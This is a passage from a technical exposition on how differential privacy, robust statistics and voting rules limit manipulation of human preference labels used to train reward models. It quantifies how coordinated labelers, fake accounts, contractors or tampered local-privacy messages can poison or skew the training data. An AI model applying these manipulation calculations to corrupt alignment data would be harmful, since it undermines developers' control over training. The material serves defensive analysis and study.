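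In the running example, nε is 100. Corrupting 1% of the labelers, or 10 people, can multiply the failure probability by up to e, or about 2.7. Corrupting 10% can multiply it by up to e^10, or about 22,000. A method that fails 1% of the time on honest data will therefore fail at most 2.7% of the time with 1% corruption. The bound exceeds 100% once 47 labelers are corrupted, so it guarantees nothing at 10% corruption. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 5% at that level, the developer would need a method that fails on honest data less than once in 440,000 attempts.

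Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) generalize this in *Privacy Induces Robustness*. They show that a private method can withstand corruption of a fixed share of its data, however large the dataset, if its failure probability on honest data shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows. The condition depends on dataset size because ε limits the influence of a given number of people, and a fixed share of a larger dataset contains more people. With 10,000 labelers and the same ε, 10% corruption means 1,000 people and a factor of e^100, a 44-digit number. The developer could use the larger dataset to reduce ε to 0.01, which would bring the factor back to e^10.

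Such tiny failure probabilities can be realistic. In the simplest case of the running example, the developer publishes the share of labels favoring A with noise on a scale of 1 percentage point. Suppose an error of more than 20 points counts as failure. The noise alone exceeds 20 points with probability e^(−20), or about two in a billion. If 100 labelers lie, the theorem limits the failure probability to e^(−10), or about 0.005%. A direct calculation confirms this, since 100 labelers can move the share by at most 10 points and the noise has to supply the other 10. If the developer tolerates an error of only 3 points, the failure probability on honest data is 5%, and the theorem gives no guarantee against 100 liars, as expected, because they can move the share by 10 points. The robustness therefore depends on the developer accepting a large error.

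Programmers often make an unreliable random method reliable by running it many times and taking the middle answer. Georgiev and Hopkins warn that this doesn't work well here, because each run weakens the privacy guarantee. Ten runs at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 1, so the factor for 100 corrupted labelers rises from e^10 to e^100.

Fast algorithms have particular trouble meeting the condition. For example, Georgiev and Hopkins study the problem of estimating a long list of averages when only s of them differ from zero. Their fastest method needs data proportional to s² · ln(1/β). Making β as small as e^(−n) would require n to exceed s² · n, which is impossible. A slower method needs data proportional to s² + ln(1/β) and can meet the condition. They also give evidence that, for some problems, no fast private method can be this reliable, because such a method would solve a robust estimation problem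 that researchers believe is intractable.

The condition on δ is just as strict. If k people's data change, the failure probability is at most e^(kε) · (β + kδ), where β is the failure probability on honest data. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, this bound exceeds 100% at 73 corrupted labelers even if β = 0. Researchers usually let δ shrink like a power of 1/n, but protecting against a fixed share of corrupted labelers requires δ to shrink exponentially in n too.

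The language models that Zhang and colleagues trained with user-level privacy are far from meeting these conditions. Even at their stricter setting, ε = 3, corrupting 1% of the 1,800 users allows a factor of e^54. This theorem therefore doesn't show that those models resist poisoning, though they may for other reasons.

### Turning a robust method into a private one

Robust methods also make a good starting point for private ones, as Dwork and Lei (2009) noticed in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*. Statisticians had already spent decades designing methods that a few bad values cannot upset. A method that hardly reacts to one person's data needs only a little noise to hide that person.

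Dwork and Lei illustrate this with the median. Suppose each of 1,000 labelers compares A and B 100 times, and the developer wants the median labeler's percentage of picks for A. In some datasets, one person can move the median a long way, so its worst-case sensitivity is large, and adding enough noise to cover the worst case would make the answer useless. Dwork and Lei instead divide the scale into bins and count how many people's data would have to change to move the median out of its bin. One person can change that count by at most 1, so a little noise is enough to test it privately. If the noisy count is too low, the method gives no answer. Otherwise it releases the median with noise about as wide as a bin. With 1,000 labelers, the count has to reach about 50.

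They called this approach propose-test-release. It can convert other robust methods too, but Asi and colleagues point out that the resulting error is larger than necessary by a factor of about 1/ε, which is ten when ε = 0.1.

Asi and colleagues removed this loss with a different conversion, which Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, found independently. It gives every candidate answer a score: the number of people whose data would have to change before the robust method returned that answer. It then applies the exponential mechanism, described earlier, to these scores. The probability of answer t is proportional to

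e^(−ε · changes(t)/2).

The robust method's actual answer requires no changes to the data, so it is the most likely output. Changing one person's data alters each score by at most 1, so the result is ε-differentially private. *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy* (2020) had already studied this "inverse-sensitivity mechanism" and given the median as a case where the scores are easy to compute.

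Suppose every honest labeler picks A with probability 0.6. Their percentages of A choices then fall mostly between 50 and 70, with a median of 60. About 538 labelers have percentages of 60 or less, so raising the median to 61 requires changing 39 of them. Raising it to 62 requires 119 changes, and lowering it to 59 requires 43. At ε = 0.1, the mechanism returns 60 with probability 79%, 61 with probability 11% and 59 with probability 9%.

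The mechanism's accuracy follows from the robustness of the median. *Universal Private Estimators* (2021) states the general bound that, with probability at least 1 − β, the mechanism picks an answer that the original method would return after at most (2/ε) · ln(N/β) changes, where N is the number of candidates. With the 101 candidates from 0 to 100 and β = 0.05, the bound is 152 changes, or 15.2% of the labelers. If the median stays accurate when that many labelers are corrupted, the private answer is accurate too. Here, 152 changes can move the median no further than 58 or 62.

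For estimating a single number, this conversion is about as good as any. Asi and colleagues prove that the best possible error under ε-differential privacy matches, up to a constant factor, the best possible error when an attacker corrupts a share of the data of roughly ln(n)/(nε), which is about 7% in the running example. The match requires the private and robust methods to have slightly different failure probabilities.

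A reward model has far more than one number in it, and here the conversion becomes expensive. If the answer consists of d numbers, the robust method has to tolerate a corrupted share of about

2 · (d · ln(R/α + 1) + ln(1/β))/(nε),

where R is the size of the range of possible answers and α is the desired accuracy. Take a modest model with 1,000 adjustable parameters, R/α = 10 and ε = 0.1. A robust method that tolerates 10% corruption would need about 480,000 labelers. Neural reward models commonly have billions of parameters. The bound can be too pessimistic, and Hopkins and colleagues describe a case where less data is enough: estimating many averages at once when only the worst error matters. But the improvement there is nowhere near large enough to close the gap.

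The scores can also be hard to compute. For a median, the developer only has to count labelers, but in general, finding the smallest set of changes that produces a given answer means searching an enormous number of datasets. Hopkins and colleagues found efficient versions for some standard problems, such as estimating the averages and correlations of bell-curve data, but those problems have a mathematical structure that neural networks lack.

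If δ = 0, the conversion also requires a bounded range of answers. An attacker who controls half the data can move the median of unbounded values anywhere, and a method that gives every possible answer some probability would have to spread that probability over an infinite range. Percentages are already bounded, and the developer can cap reward scores. If δ is positive, the developer can leave the range unbounded by first testing privately whether the data are well behaved and refusing to answer if they aren't.

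### Why privacy and robustness are different properties

Despite the two conversions, privacy and robustness are different properties. A privacy guarantee must hold for every possible dataset, including those that violate the assumptions a robustness guarantee makes about the honest data. Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker (2021), in *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations*, give this as one of two reasons why a robust method isn't automatically private.

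The median shows why the assumption matters. Suppose the 1,000 labelers no longer roughly agree, and 501 pick A 10% of the time while 499 pick it 90% of the time. The median is 10, but changing two people's answers moves it to 90, so it isn't robust on this dataset. The private version still protects everyone by giving up accuracy. Any value from 10 to 90 can become the median with at most two changes, so the mechanism picks almost uniformly among them. Preference data on contested topics, such as divisive political questions, may well look like this. A robustness proof that assumes honest labelers mostly agree can therefore fail to apply where somebody has a reason to manipulate the result.

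Kothari and colleagues' other reason is that privacy has to protect ordinary data as well as extreme data. A robust method can discard outliers and then compute an exact average of everyone else's data, but that average still depends on each remaining person and reveals something about them.

Another difference is that robustness concerns how far the answer is from the truth, while privacy concerns how the answer changes when the data change. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the median of n values from a bell curve. If an attacker corrupts a share η of the values, the error is of order η + 1/√n. When only one value in 1,000 is corrupted, the second term dominates, and the bound would allow that value to move the median by about 0.03 standard deviations. It actually moves the median by only about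 1/n, or 0.001. The usual measure of robustness does not capture this difference, although a labeler deciding whether to lie cares about how far one person can move the answer.

Iverson and colleagues also prove that accuracy limits how steady an estimate can be. If a method estimates d averages from n people's data with the best possible accuracy, an attacker who controls a share η of the data can move its answer by an amount of order η + √(ηd/n). With 1,000 people and 1% corruption, the second term is 0.003 for a single average but 0.1 for 1,000 averages. A developer who wants a model with many parameters to react less than this has to accept a larger error on honest data. The authors believe researchers do not yet fully understand how this kind of steadiness relates to differential privacy.

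Assumptions about the honest data can make it possible to recover a statistic that corruption would otherwise distort. An ordinary average is the standard example of a method that isn't robust, because one extreme value can move it by any amount. In *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) recover the average of the original data after an attacker has corrupted part of it, then use the conversion of Hopkins and colleagues to make the result private. The recovery works because they assume the honest values follow a bell curve of known shape, so an attacker who moves the average far also leaves visible traces in the data.

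### A small share or a constant one

When honest labelers agree, a median withstands far more corruption than differential privacy alone can guarantee. In the table, honest labelers pick A 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, and corrupted ones always pick A. The second column gives the factor by which privacy alone allows the failure probability to grow at ε = 0.1. The other columns give the typical average and median without noise.

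| Corrupted labelers out of 1,000 | Growth in failure probability that privacy allows | Average percentage for A | Median percentage for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 60.4 | 60 |
| 100 | 22,000 times | 64 | 61 |
| 300 | 10 trillion times | 72 | 63 |
| 490 | 2 × 10^21 times | 79.6 | 70 |

The median fails only when dishonest labelers become a majority. With 510 corrupted labelers, it jumps to 100. The share of corrupted labelers the median can tolerate doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, whereas the share that differential privacy can protect against at a fixed ε shrinks as the number of labelers grows.

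A developer can have both properties by making the median private with the inverse-sensitivity mechanism. The median tolerates a large corrupted share, and the mechanism's noise limits any one person's influence. With 100 corrupted labelers and ε = 0.1, the mechanism returns 60 or 61 with 95% probability. Using medians to learn a whole reward model is harder and is discussed later with the voting rules.

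*SquareχPO* protects against a constant share of corrupted preference labels by replacing the usual penalty of −log p, which has no upper limit, with (1 − p)², which never exceeds 1. Here p is the probability that the model gave to the recorded pick. If p is 1%, the label pulls on the scores with a strength of 0.99 under the usual penalty but only 0.02 under the squared one. The squared penalty therefore removes most of the influence of implausible lies, and of surprising honest labels too.

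When the developer collects the raw labels and adds privacy protection during training, the error bound for *SquareχPO* is the sum of a privacy term and a corruption term, so neither makes the other worse. However, the privacy guarantee is only item-level. The proof also assumes that the attacker controls a random set of labels, though the attacker can choose their values. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* allows the attacker to inspect the data before picking which labels to alter. This is closer to the behavior of a group that labels honestly except on the few topics it cares about.

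## Proofs of how many coordinated labelers defeat the guarantee

A labeler whose own labels barely affect a model can recruit other labelers or open more accounts. Differential privacy still limits what such a group can achieve, but the limit loosens with every added member. At ε = 0.1, it gives little protection against a few dozen people.

### How the limit grows with the group

Pai and Roth extend their bound on one liar's gain to coalitions. By group privacy, k labelers acting together can multiply any member's expected value from the policy by at most e^(kε). If values lie between 0 and 1, each member gains at most e^(kε) − 1, which is at most 2kε when kε ≤ 1. The bound holds even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to the coalition.

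Pai and Roth add that k must be much smaller than 1/ε, which is ten when ε = 0.1. Their formula limits the gain to 0.4 for two labelers, but for five it gives 1, which is no limit.

Much of this weakness comes from the simple formula. The argument that limited one labeler's effect to tanh(ε/2) used only the two privacy inequalities, and group privacy supplies the same inequalities with kε in place of ε. So k labelers can shift the chance of any outcome by at most

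tanh(kε/2) = (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^(kε) + 1).

Ding, He and Zhu (2026) prove this bound in *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* as a step toward finding how accurate private synthetic data can be. The bound also limits what each member can gain.

The bound is still slightly loose for groups because it treats the k changes as one big change, while privacy limits each change separately. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the exact limit by applying the one-person limit k times in a row. For an even number of labelers, the exact limit is 1 − e^(−kε/2). Each labeler in the first half of the group can multiply an outcome's probability by e^ε. That brings the probability to about one half, and each remaining labeler can then only divide the probability that the outcome doesn't happen by e^ε.

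The table gives all three limits for the running example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.

| Coordinated labelers out of 1,000 | 2kε | tanh(kε/2) | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | no limit | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 10 | no limit | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 20 | no limit | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 50 | no limit | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 100 | no limit | 0.9999 | 0.993 |

Some ordinary procedures reach the theorem's limit exactly. Suppose the developer adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1 percentage point to the share of labels for A, and adopts A if the noisy share exceeds 50%. If ten labelers switch all their picks from B to A, the true share might rise from 49.5% to 50.5%. The chance of adopting A then rises from 30.3% to 69.7%, an increase of 0.39, which is the most the theorem allows. The increase is this large only when the true share is close to 50%. If the true share starts at 40%, the same ten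 people raise A's chance only from 0.002% to 0.006%.

Developers often use Gaussian (bell-curve) noise instead. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* describes such a procedure by a number μ, the sensitivity divided by the noise's standard deviation, and shows that μ for a group of k people is exactly k times μ for one person. If μ is 0.125 for one labeler, that labeler can shift an outcome's probability by up to 0.05, ten labelers by 0.47 and fifty by 0.998. A lone labeler has about as much influence as under Laplace noise, but the protection fails at a smaller group size because Gaussian noise is rarely large enough to hide a large group's influence.

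### How δ grows

When δ is positive, the allowance for exceptions also grows with the group. Each additional labeler multiplies the existing allowance by e^ε and adds another δ, which produces the δ term in the earlier formula for rare outcomes. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, that term is 0.00016 for ten labelers and 0.014 for fifty, and it exceeds 1 at 93 labelers. A simpler formula, k · e^(kε) · δ, gives a looser bound of 0.074 for fifty labelers. *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) corrects several results that had dropped the factor k from this formula. Without k, the figure for fifty labelers would be 0.0015, about a tenth of the correct 0.014.

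This growth looks alarming, but it hardly affects the table. Ding and colleagues show that a positive δ raises the limit on the shift from tanh(kε/2) to at most

tanh(kε/2) · (1 + 2δ/(e^ε − 1)).

Here the extra factor is 1.0002 for any group size. The growing δ matters mainly for rare outcomes, such as the planted behaviors discussed earlier.

### One influence behind many units

All these formulas count the units that the guarantee protects, so one person who controls many units has the power of a coalition without needing anyone else to cooperate.

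Item-level protection makes the guarantee easy to defeat. The labeler from the first section, whose 100 comparisons raised ε from 0.1 to 10, can shift an outcome by up to 0.993. Falsifying just ten labels can shift it by up to 0.39.

Instead of setting a tiny ε for each comparison, the developer can keep one randomly chosen comparison from each labeler, as *Learning with User-Level Local Differential Privacy* (2024) describes. The paper studies the local version of differential privacy, but this method also works when the developer collects the raw labels. In the running example, the developer keeps 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons. If they all concern A and B, the privacy noise still has a scale of 1 percentage point, because one label in 1,000 is the same share as 100 in 100,000. The random choice of labels adds a typical error of about 1.5 points. A reward model that must cover many kinds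 of prompts would be harmed much more by losing 99% of its data.

User-level protection solves the problem only if each person has one account. Someone with 50 accounts can shift the probability of an outcome by up to 0.92 instead of 0.05. To limit that person's influence to 0.05 again, the developer would have to lower ε to 0.002, which would raise the scale of the noise on the share of labels for A to 50 percentage points.

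Fake accounts may also add data instead of replacing somebody else's. *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* (2021) states group privacy for this case, where k is the number of users who join or leave, and the formulas are the same. Developers need to check which kind of change a method's ε refers to. Replacing a labeler means removing one and adding another, so a method with ε = 0.1 for additions and removals may have ε = 0.2 for replacements.

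A labeling contractor can create the same problem without any fake accounts. Suppose one company supplies 100 of the 1,000 labelers and tells them how to judge political answers. One manager has the influence of 100 people. The developer could treat everything from that company as a single unit, but the company can move the share of labels for A by 10 points, so the noise at ε = 0.1 would need a scale of 100 points. To bring the noise scale back to 1 point, the developer would need a thousand companies of equal size.

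Labelers can also depend on a common source without meaning to. If 300 of them paste their comparisons into the same chatbot and submit its answers, an update to the chatbot can change all 300 people's labels at once. Whoever controls the chatbot then has the influence of a group of 300, even if the labelers don't know one another. The guarantee still holds, because differential privacy doesn't assume that people act independently. But a developer who expects at most five dishonest labelers would be looking at the wrong row of the table. The later section on observations discusses how often real labelers coordinate.

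### Making extra accounts useless

A developer might instead look for a rule under which nobody gains by voting more than once, a property economists call false-name-proofness. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, find that no rule that counts votes can meet both this requirement and the requirement that nobody does worse by voting than by abstaining.

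They consider a voter and a duplicate account with the same preferences. If duplicates never help, the voter likes the outcome at least as much without the duplicate's vote as with it. If voting never hurts, the voter also likes the outcome at least as much with that vote as without it, because the duplicate has the same preferences. A voter who is never indifferent between two different outcomes must therefore get the same outcome with or without the duplicate.

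Removing duplicates one at a time shows that the result can depend only on which preferences are present, not on how many people hold each one. If 999 labelers prefer A and one prefers B, the result must be the same as if one preferred A and 999 preferred B. A rule without randomness would have to favor A or B in advance, so it can't treat them equally.

Randomizing the rule helps very little. Bonifacio and Fioravanti summarize an earlier theorem about random rules that treat voters alike and options alike, never leave a voter worse off for voting, and resist manipulation through extra votes of any kind. Such a rule sometimes picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if they disagree. With only two options, one dissenter among 1,000 labelers turns the decision into a coin toss.

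Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, observe that results like this assume extra votes are free. If each account costs something, the rule only has to keep the gain from one more account below that cost. With two options, a rule can do this and still pick the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows.

Differential privacy fits this approach well. If ε = 0.1 covers adding an account, each extra account can shift the outcome by at most 0.05. A person who would pay $100 to have the best policy instead of the worst gains at most $5 from each extra account, and has no reason to open any if doing so takes more than $5 worth of money or effort. But the protection depends on low stakes. To deter the campaign group that would pay $1 million, each account would have to take $50,000 worth.

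### Why an accurate rule must let some group win

Better privacy can't remove the power of groups altogether, because a rule that follows the majority has to respond when enough people change their minds. Suppose each of 1,000 labelers favors either A or B. The developer wants a rule that picks the majority's choice with probability 0.9 when support for A is 55%, and also when it is 45%. The chance of picking A must then be 0.9 with 550 supporters and 0.1 with 450. These two datasets differ in 100 labelers, so group privacy with δ = 0 requires

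0.9 ≤ e^(100ε) · 0.1, and therefore ε ≥ ln(9)/100 ≈ 0.022.

The exact group limit raises the minimum ε to about 0.032. The minimum can't be any higher, because adding Laplace noise to the count of A's supporters achieves the required accuracy at that ε.

The 100 labelers who switch sides raise A's chance from 10% to 90%. They can do this under any rule with the stated accuracy, private or not. They may have sincerely changed their minds, taken bribes or lost control of their accounts. The labels are identical in all three cases, so a rule that uses only labels must produce the same probabilities. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs other information, such as who is paying the labelers or when they opened their accounts.

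This power alone doesn't give labelers a reason to lie. In a majority vote between two options, labelers who want A can do no better than vote for A, even as a group. The proof matters for groups that an attacker has bought, hacked or invented. With three or more options, groups with real preferences also become a problem, because they can gain by misreporting their lower choices.

Ding and colleagues use similar reasoning to find the smallest error a private estimate can have. They take datasets that a private procedure can barely distinguish, and conclude that it must often be wrong on at least one of them. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the share of labelers who favor A, and consider two datasets that differ in 20 people and whose true shares differ by 2 percentage points. At ε = 0.1, changing 20 people's data can change the probability of any set of results by at most 0.63, so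 one can pair the procedure's runs on the two datasets so that at least 37% of the pairs give the same answer. Because the true shares are 2 points apart, the two errors in each of those pairs average at least 1 point. The average error over both datasets is therefore at least 0.37 percentage points.

The minimum error rises as ε falls, because limiting the influence of some labelers more strictly also makes the procedure respond less to all of them. If the developer wants 100 labelers to have no more influence than one has in the running example, a shift of 0.05, ε must be 0.001. Even if all 1,000 labelers then switched from B to A, they could shift the procedure's results by only 0.39. By the same argument, its average error on these two unanimous datasets would be at least 30 percentage points.

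### Limiting a group to its share of the population

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, accept that groups will have influence and try to keep it in line with their size. They define a group as everyone who ranks the same output first, and write w for the group's share of the population. Their condition, population-bounded manipulability, concerns what happens when one group misreports its rankings and everyone else's stay the same. The chance that the policy then chooses the group's favorite must be at most

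γ₁ · w + γ₂, where γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

This is below 1 unless w is 1, so a group can be certain of getting its favorite only if it includes everybody.

Ordinary RLHF does not meet the condition. Kim and colleagues show that if labelers compare every pair of outputs equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores put the outputs in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each labeler gives an output one point for every other output they rank below it. Without a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the trained policy always chooses the output with the highest Borda count.

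In their example, 30% of labelers rank three outputs in the order A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The average points are 1.3 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.5 for C, so the policy always chooses A. If B's supporters falsely rank A last, A drops to 0.85 and C rises to 0.95, while B stays at 1.2, so the policy always chooses B. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that looks for a policy no other policy can beat in head-to-head comparisons, fails too. Kim and colleagues describe a case where a third of the labelers can make the policy put nearly all its probability on their favorite.

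Their own method first finds each output's worst head-to-head result, u, which is the smallest share of labelers who prefer it across its comparisons with each other output. Everyone who ranks an output first picks it in every comparison, so u is at least w. The developer can compute u from the comparisons without knowing who belongs to which group. The policy then chooses each output with probability proportional to its u.

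In the example, honest labels give u values of 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.25 for C. The policy chooses them with probabilities of 44%, 36% and 20%. If B's supporters put A last, only 30% of labelers appear to prefer A to C, and A's u drops to 0.30. The three values now add up to 1, so B's chance rises to 45%. The lie raises B's chance by 9 percentage points, compared with 100 under the Borda count.

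The proof of the general bound follows the same steps. A group can't raise its favorite's u by lying, because its members already pick that output every time. It can only lower the other outputs' values. But each of those stays at least as large as the share of labelers who rank that output first, and these shares add up to 1 − w. The chance of the group's favorite is therefore at most

u/(u + 1 − w) ≤ (1 + w)/2.

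A group with 10% of the population can get its favorite chosen at most 55% of the time. The group can get close to 55% only if nearly everyone else also likes its favorite. If nobody outside the group prefers that favorite to the alternatives, u can be as low as 0.1, and the middle expression gives 10%. For a single labeler among 1,000, the general bound of 50.05% is too loose to be useful, and differential privacy gives a much better guarantee.

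A rule called random dictatorship has a tighter bound. It picks one labeler at random and chooses that person's favorite, so a group with share w of the labelers gets its favorite with probability w (10% for a 10% group) and can't increase this by lying. The rule is also strategyproof, as the section on voting rules explains.

Like training on one random labeler's data, random dictatorship with 1,000 labelers satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. When ε is 0, δ grows only in proportion to the group's size, so 100 labelers can shift an outcome's probability by at most 0.1. In the running example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, they could shift it by up to 0.993. Random dictatorship protects much better against large coalitions, though privacy researchers would reject it because it reveals one person's favorite outright.

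No rule that respects unanimity can improve on this for every group. If all 1,000 labelers start out favoring B and switch to A in ten successive blocks of 100, the probability that the rule picks A must rise from 0 to 1, so at least one block must raise it by 0.1 or more.

### What proportional influence costs

Both proportional rules give up accuracy in following the majority. Random dictatorship follows a 55% majority only 55% of the time, which is why it can keep 100 labelers from swinging the result.

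Proportional rules also give a malicious group a guaranteed share of the outcomes. If 90% of labelers choose a safe answer and 10% choose a harmful one, random dictatorship produces the harmful answer 10% of the time. The method of Kim and colleagues does the same when there are only two answers. A private majority vote at ε = 0.1 would almost never choose the harmful answer against such a large majority. Majority rule is therefore safer against a small group of saboteurs, but a proportional rule limits the damage if they make up nearly half of the labelers.

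Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films to measure how much accuracy their method loses. They counted how often people preferred the film a policy chose to one picked at random. RLHF scored 0.778, their method scored 0.599, and random choice would score 0.5. They also tested versions that give extra weight to outputs with a high u, which brings the method closer to majority rule. With a moderate amount of extra weight, a group gained 0.0009 on average by manipulating its rankings, compared with 0.061 under RLHF.

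In a language-model test with ten possible answers about favorite colors, the unweighted method won 62% of comparisons against the original model, and direct preference optimization won 86%. Kim and colleagues did not measure manipulation in their language-model tests.

Random dictatorship also has a practical problem, because it needs each labeler's favorite, which totals from pairwise comparisons don't reveal. Kim and colleagues give two populations that produce the same totals. In the first, a third of the labelers rank A, B, C, a third rank B, A, C and a third rank C, A, B. In the second, two thirds rank A, B, C and one third rank C, B, A. In both populations, two thirds of labelers prefer A to B, A to C and B to C. But random dictatorship should choose B a third of the time in the first population and never in the second. A developer who records who made each comparison could work out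 each labeler's favorite from a short list, but not from all the answers a language model might give.

The bound (1 + w)/2 also applies only to people who share a favorite and want to promote it. The theorem doesn't cover a coalition of B's and C's supporters who agree to put A last. A's supporters still give A some protection, since A's u can't fall below their share.

Neither proportional rule detects fake accounts. The theorems take the population shares as given, so someone who controls 100 of 1,000 accounts counts as a 10% group. Kim and colleagues derive the shares from comparisons, so a labeler who submits ten times as many comparisons counts ten times as much unless the developer corrects for it. Under random dictatorship, a person who controls fifty of the 1,000 accounts instead of ten has a 5% chance of deciding the outcome instead of 1%. At ε = 0.1, the same increase raises the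 limit under differential privacy from 0.39 to 0.92.

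## Proofs that noise added before collection makes manipulation easier

The protections described so far mostly rely on noise that the developer adds after collecting the labels. Labelers can instead randomize their own answers before sending them, which hides the true answers even from the developer. But a dishonest labeler can then skip the randomization, and the developer's correction for everyone else's noise multiplies the effect of the dishonest answer.

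### Randomized response for a preference label

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, note that some labelers may be unwilling, or legally unable, to share their raw feedback. Local differential privacy is meant for these labelers. Each labeler's device randomizes the true answer and sends only the resulting message. The procedure is ε-locally private if changing the true answer changes the probability of any message by a factor of at most e^ε.

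Google, Apple and Microsoft have used such procedures to collect statistics from browsers, phones and computers. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that local methods for preference data mainly use randomized response. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) applies randomized response to answers from the World Values Survey, which asks about subjects such as religion and politics.

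Under randomized response, a labeler's device keeps their choice between A and B with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and flips it otherwise. At ε = 0.2, it keeps the choice 55% of the time and flips it 45% of the time. A message for A reveals very little about the labeler's preference, because a labeler who prefers B would send the same message almost as often.

Suppose 1,000 labelers each answer one question about A and B, and 600 prefer A. On average, 510 messages will favor A: 330 from A's supporters and 180 from B's. If an answer for A counts as +1 and one for B as −1, the true average is 0.2 but the average message is only 0.02. The developer therefore has to multiply the average message by 10. In general the factor is

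c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The multiplication also magnifies random error. The average of 1,000 messages is typically off by about 0.03, so the corrected estimate is off by about 0.32, which is too much to tell whether A or B is more popular. Wu and colleagues express this loss as a smaller effective sample size, n/c(ε)². At ε = 0.2, 100,000 randomized comparisons give about as much information as 1,000 ordinary ones. The loss is larger if one labeler gives many labels and wants protection for all of them together.

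### Lying about the answer and skipping the randomization

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) shows that this correction also helps attackers. If ten of the 1,000 labelers flip their messages from B to A, the average message rises by 0.02 and the corrected estimate rises by 0.2. Flipping ten answers in a survey without privacy would raise the average by only 0.02.

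The attackers have to tamper with their messages to get this advantage. If ten of B's supporters tell their devices that they prefer A, and the devices still randomize, each labeler's chance of sending A rises from 45% to 55%. After the correction, the estimate rises by 0.02 on average, the same as without privacy. If they bypass the randomization and always send A, the average rise is 0.11. (It is 0.2 only when all ten would otherwise have sent B.)

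Even labelers who report their true preference have a reason to cheat by skipping the noise. If ten of A's supporters always send A, instead of letting their devices flip the answer 45% of the time, they raise the estimate by 0.09. They may not think of this as lying, since they do prefer A.

The earlier limits on what labelers can gain by lying about their answers still apply, because the final policy is differentially private in those answers. They don't apply to tampered messages. At ε = 0.2, a labeler who follows the procedure sends any given message at least 45% of the time, so forcing one message can multiply an outcome's probability by at most 1/0.45, or 2.2. Forcing ten messages can multiply it by up to 2,900, compared with at most e², or 7.4, for ten lies. As ε approaches zero, the limit for ten lies falls to 1, but the limit for ten forced messages never falls below 2^10, or 1,024.

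The table shows how the danger of manipulation depends on ε. The fourth column gives the effect of ten out of 1,000 labelers flipping their messages. The last column gives the share of labelers who, if recruited at random to always send A, would make an evenly split population look unanimous for A.

| ε for one answer | Chance of keeping the answer | Correction factor c(ε) | Shift from ten flipped messages | Share that makes an even split look unanimous |
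|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 20 | 0.40 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 10 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.2 | 0.04 | 46% |
| 3 | 95% | 1.1 | 0.02 | 91% |

At ε = 0.2, even if all 1,000 labelers prefer B, 182 of them can always send A and the developer will receive about 550 messages for A, the number expected if everyone preferred A.

### Why a cleverer analysis does not help

A developer might hope to remove the false messages with a robust method such as a median. Cheu and colleagues prove that this can't work, because the messages no longer contain the information it would need. Their theorem covers every ε-locally private procedure for two-way answers in which each person sends a single message without any back-and-forth. With n people, m of them dishonest, and ε no larger than about 1, the error is at least of order

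1/(ε√n) + m/(εn).

The proof first reduces every such procedure to randomized response. A device could produce any private procedure's output by applying randomized response to the true answer and then processing the result without using the true answer again. An attack on randomized response therefore works against every other procedure.

The attacker picks m labelers at random and has them all send A. Suppose the population is evenly split, ε = 0.2, and 10 of 1,000 labelers are dishonest. The developer receives about 505 messages for A, about 495 from the honest labelers and 10 from the dishonest ones. If all 1,000 labelers were honest and 55% preferred A, the developer would also receive about 505. The two cases produce nearly the same pattern of messages, so no analysis can reliably tell them apart.

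The first term in the bound is the random error, which shrinks as more people take part, and the second depends only on the dishonest share. If 1% of labelers flip their messages, the estimate can move by 0.2 whether there are 1,000 labelers or 100,000. The random error is 0.32 with 1,000 labelers, but only 0.03 with 100,000. So manipulation matters most in the large datasets that local privacy needs for accuracy.

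The formal guarantee, which is weaker than these typical figures, is that any procedure has at least a 1/78 chance of missing by a stated amount either on honest data or under attack. For 100,000 people, 1,000 of them dishonest, and ε = 0.2, that amount is 0.08.

### More than two options

Attackers gain more power when each person chooses among many options and the developer estimates how common each one is. Cheu and colleagues show that m dishonest people can then shift the estimated distribution by about m√d/(εn), where d is the number of options, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. They define the breakdown point as the largest dishonest share that any procedure can tolerate and still give useful results. It is about ε for two-way answers and about ε/√d for d options.

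A labeler who ranks five outputs has 120 possible answers. At ε = 0.2, a dishonest share of roughly 2% could be enough to hide how common each ranking is. The simplest extension of randomized response is more vulnerable because each labeler sends one noisy bit per option. With d options, m attackers among n labelers can shift the result by about md/(εn), which is √d times more than under the best procedures, which limit each person to a single bit in total.

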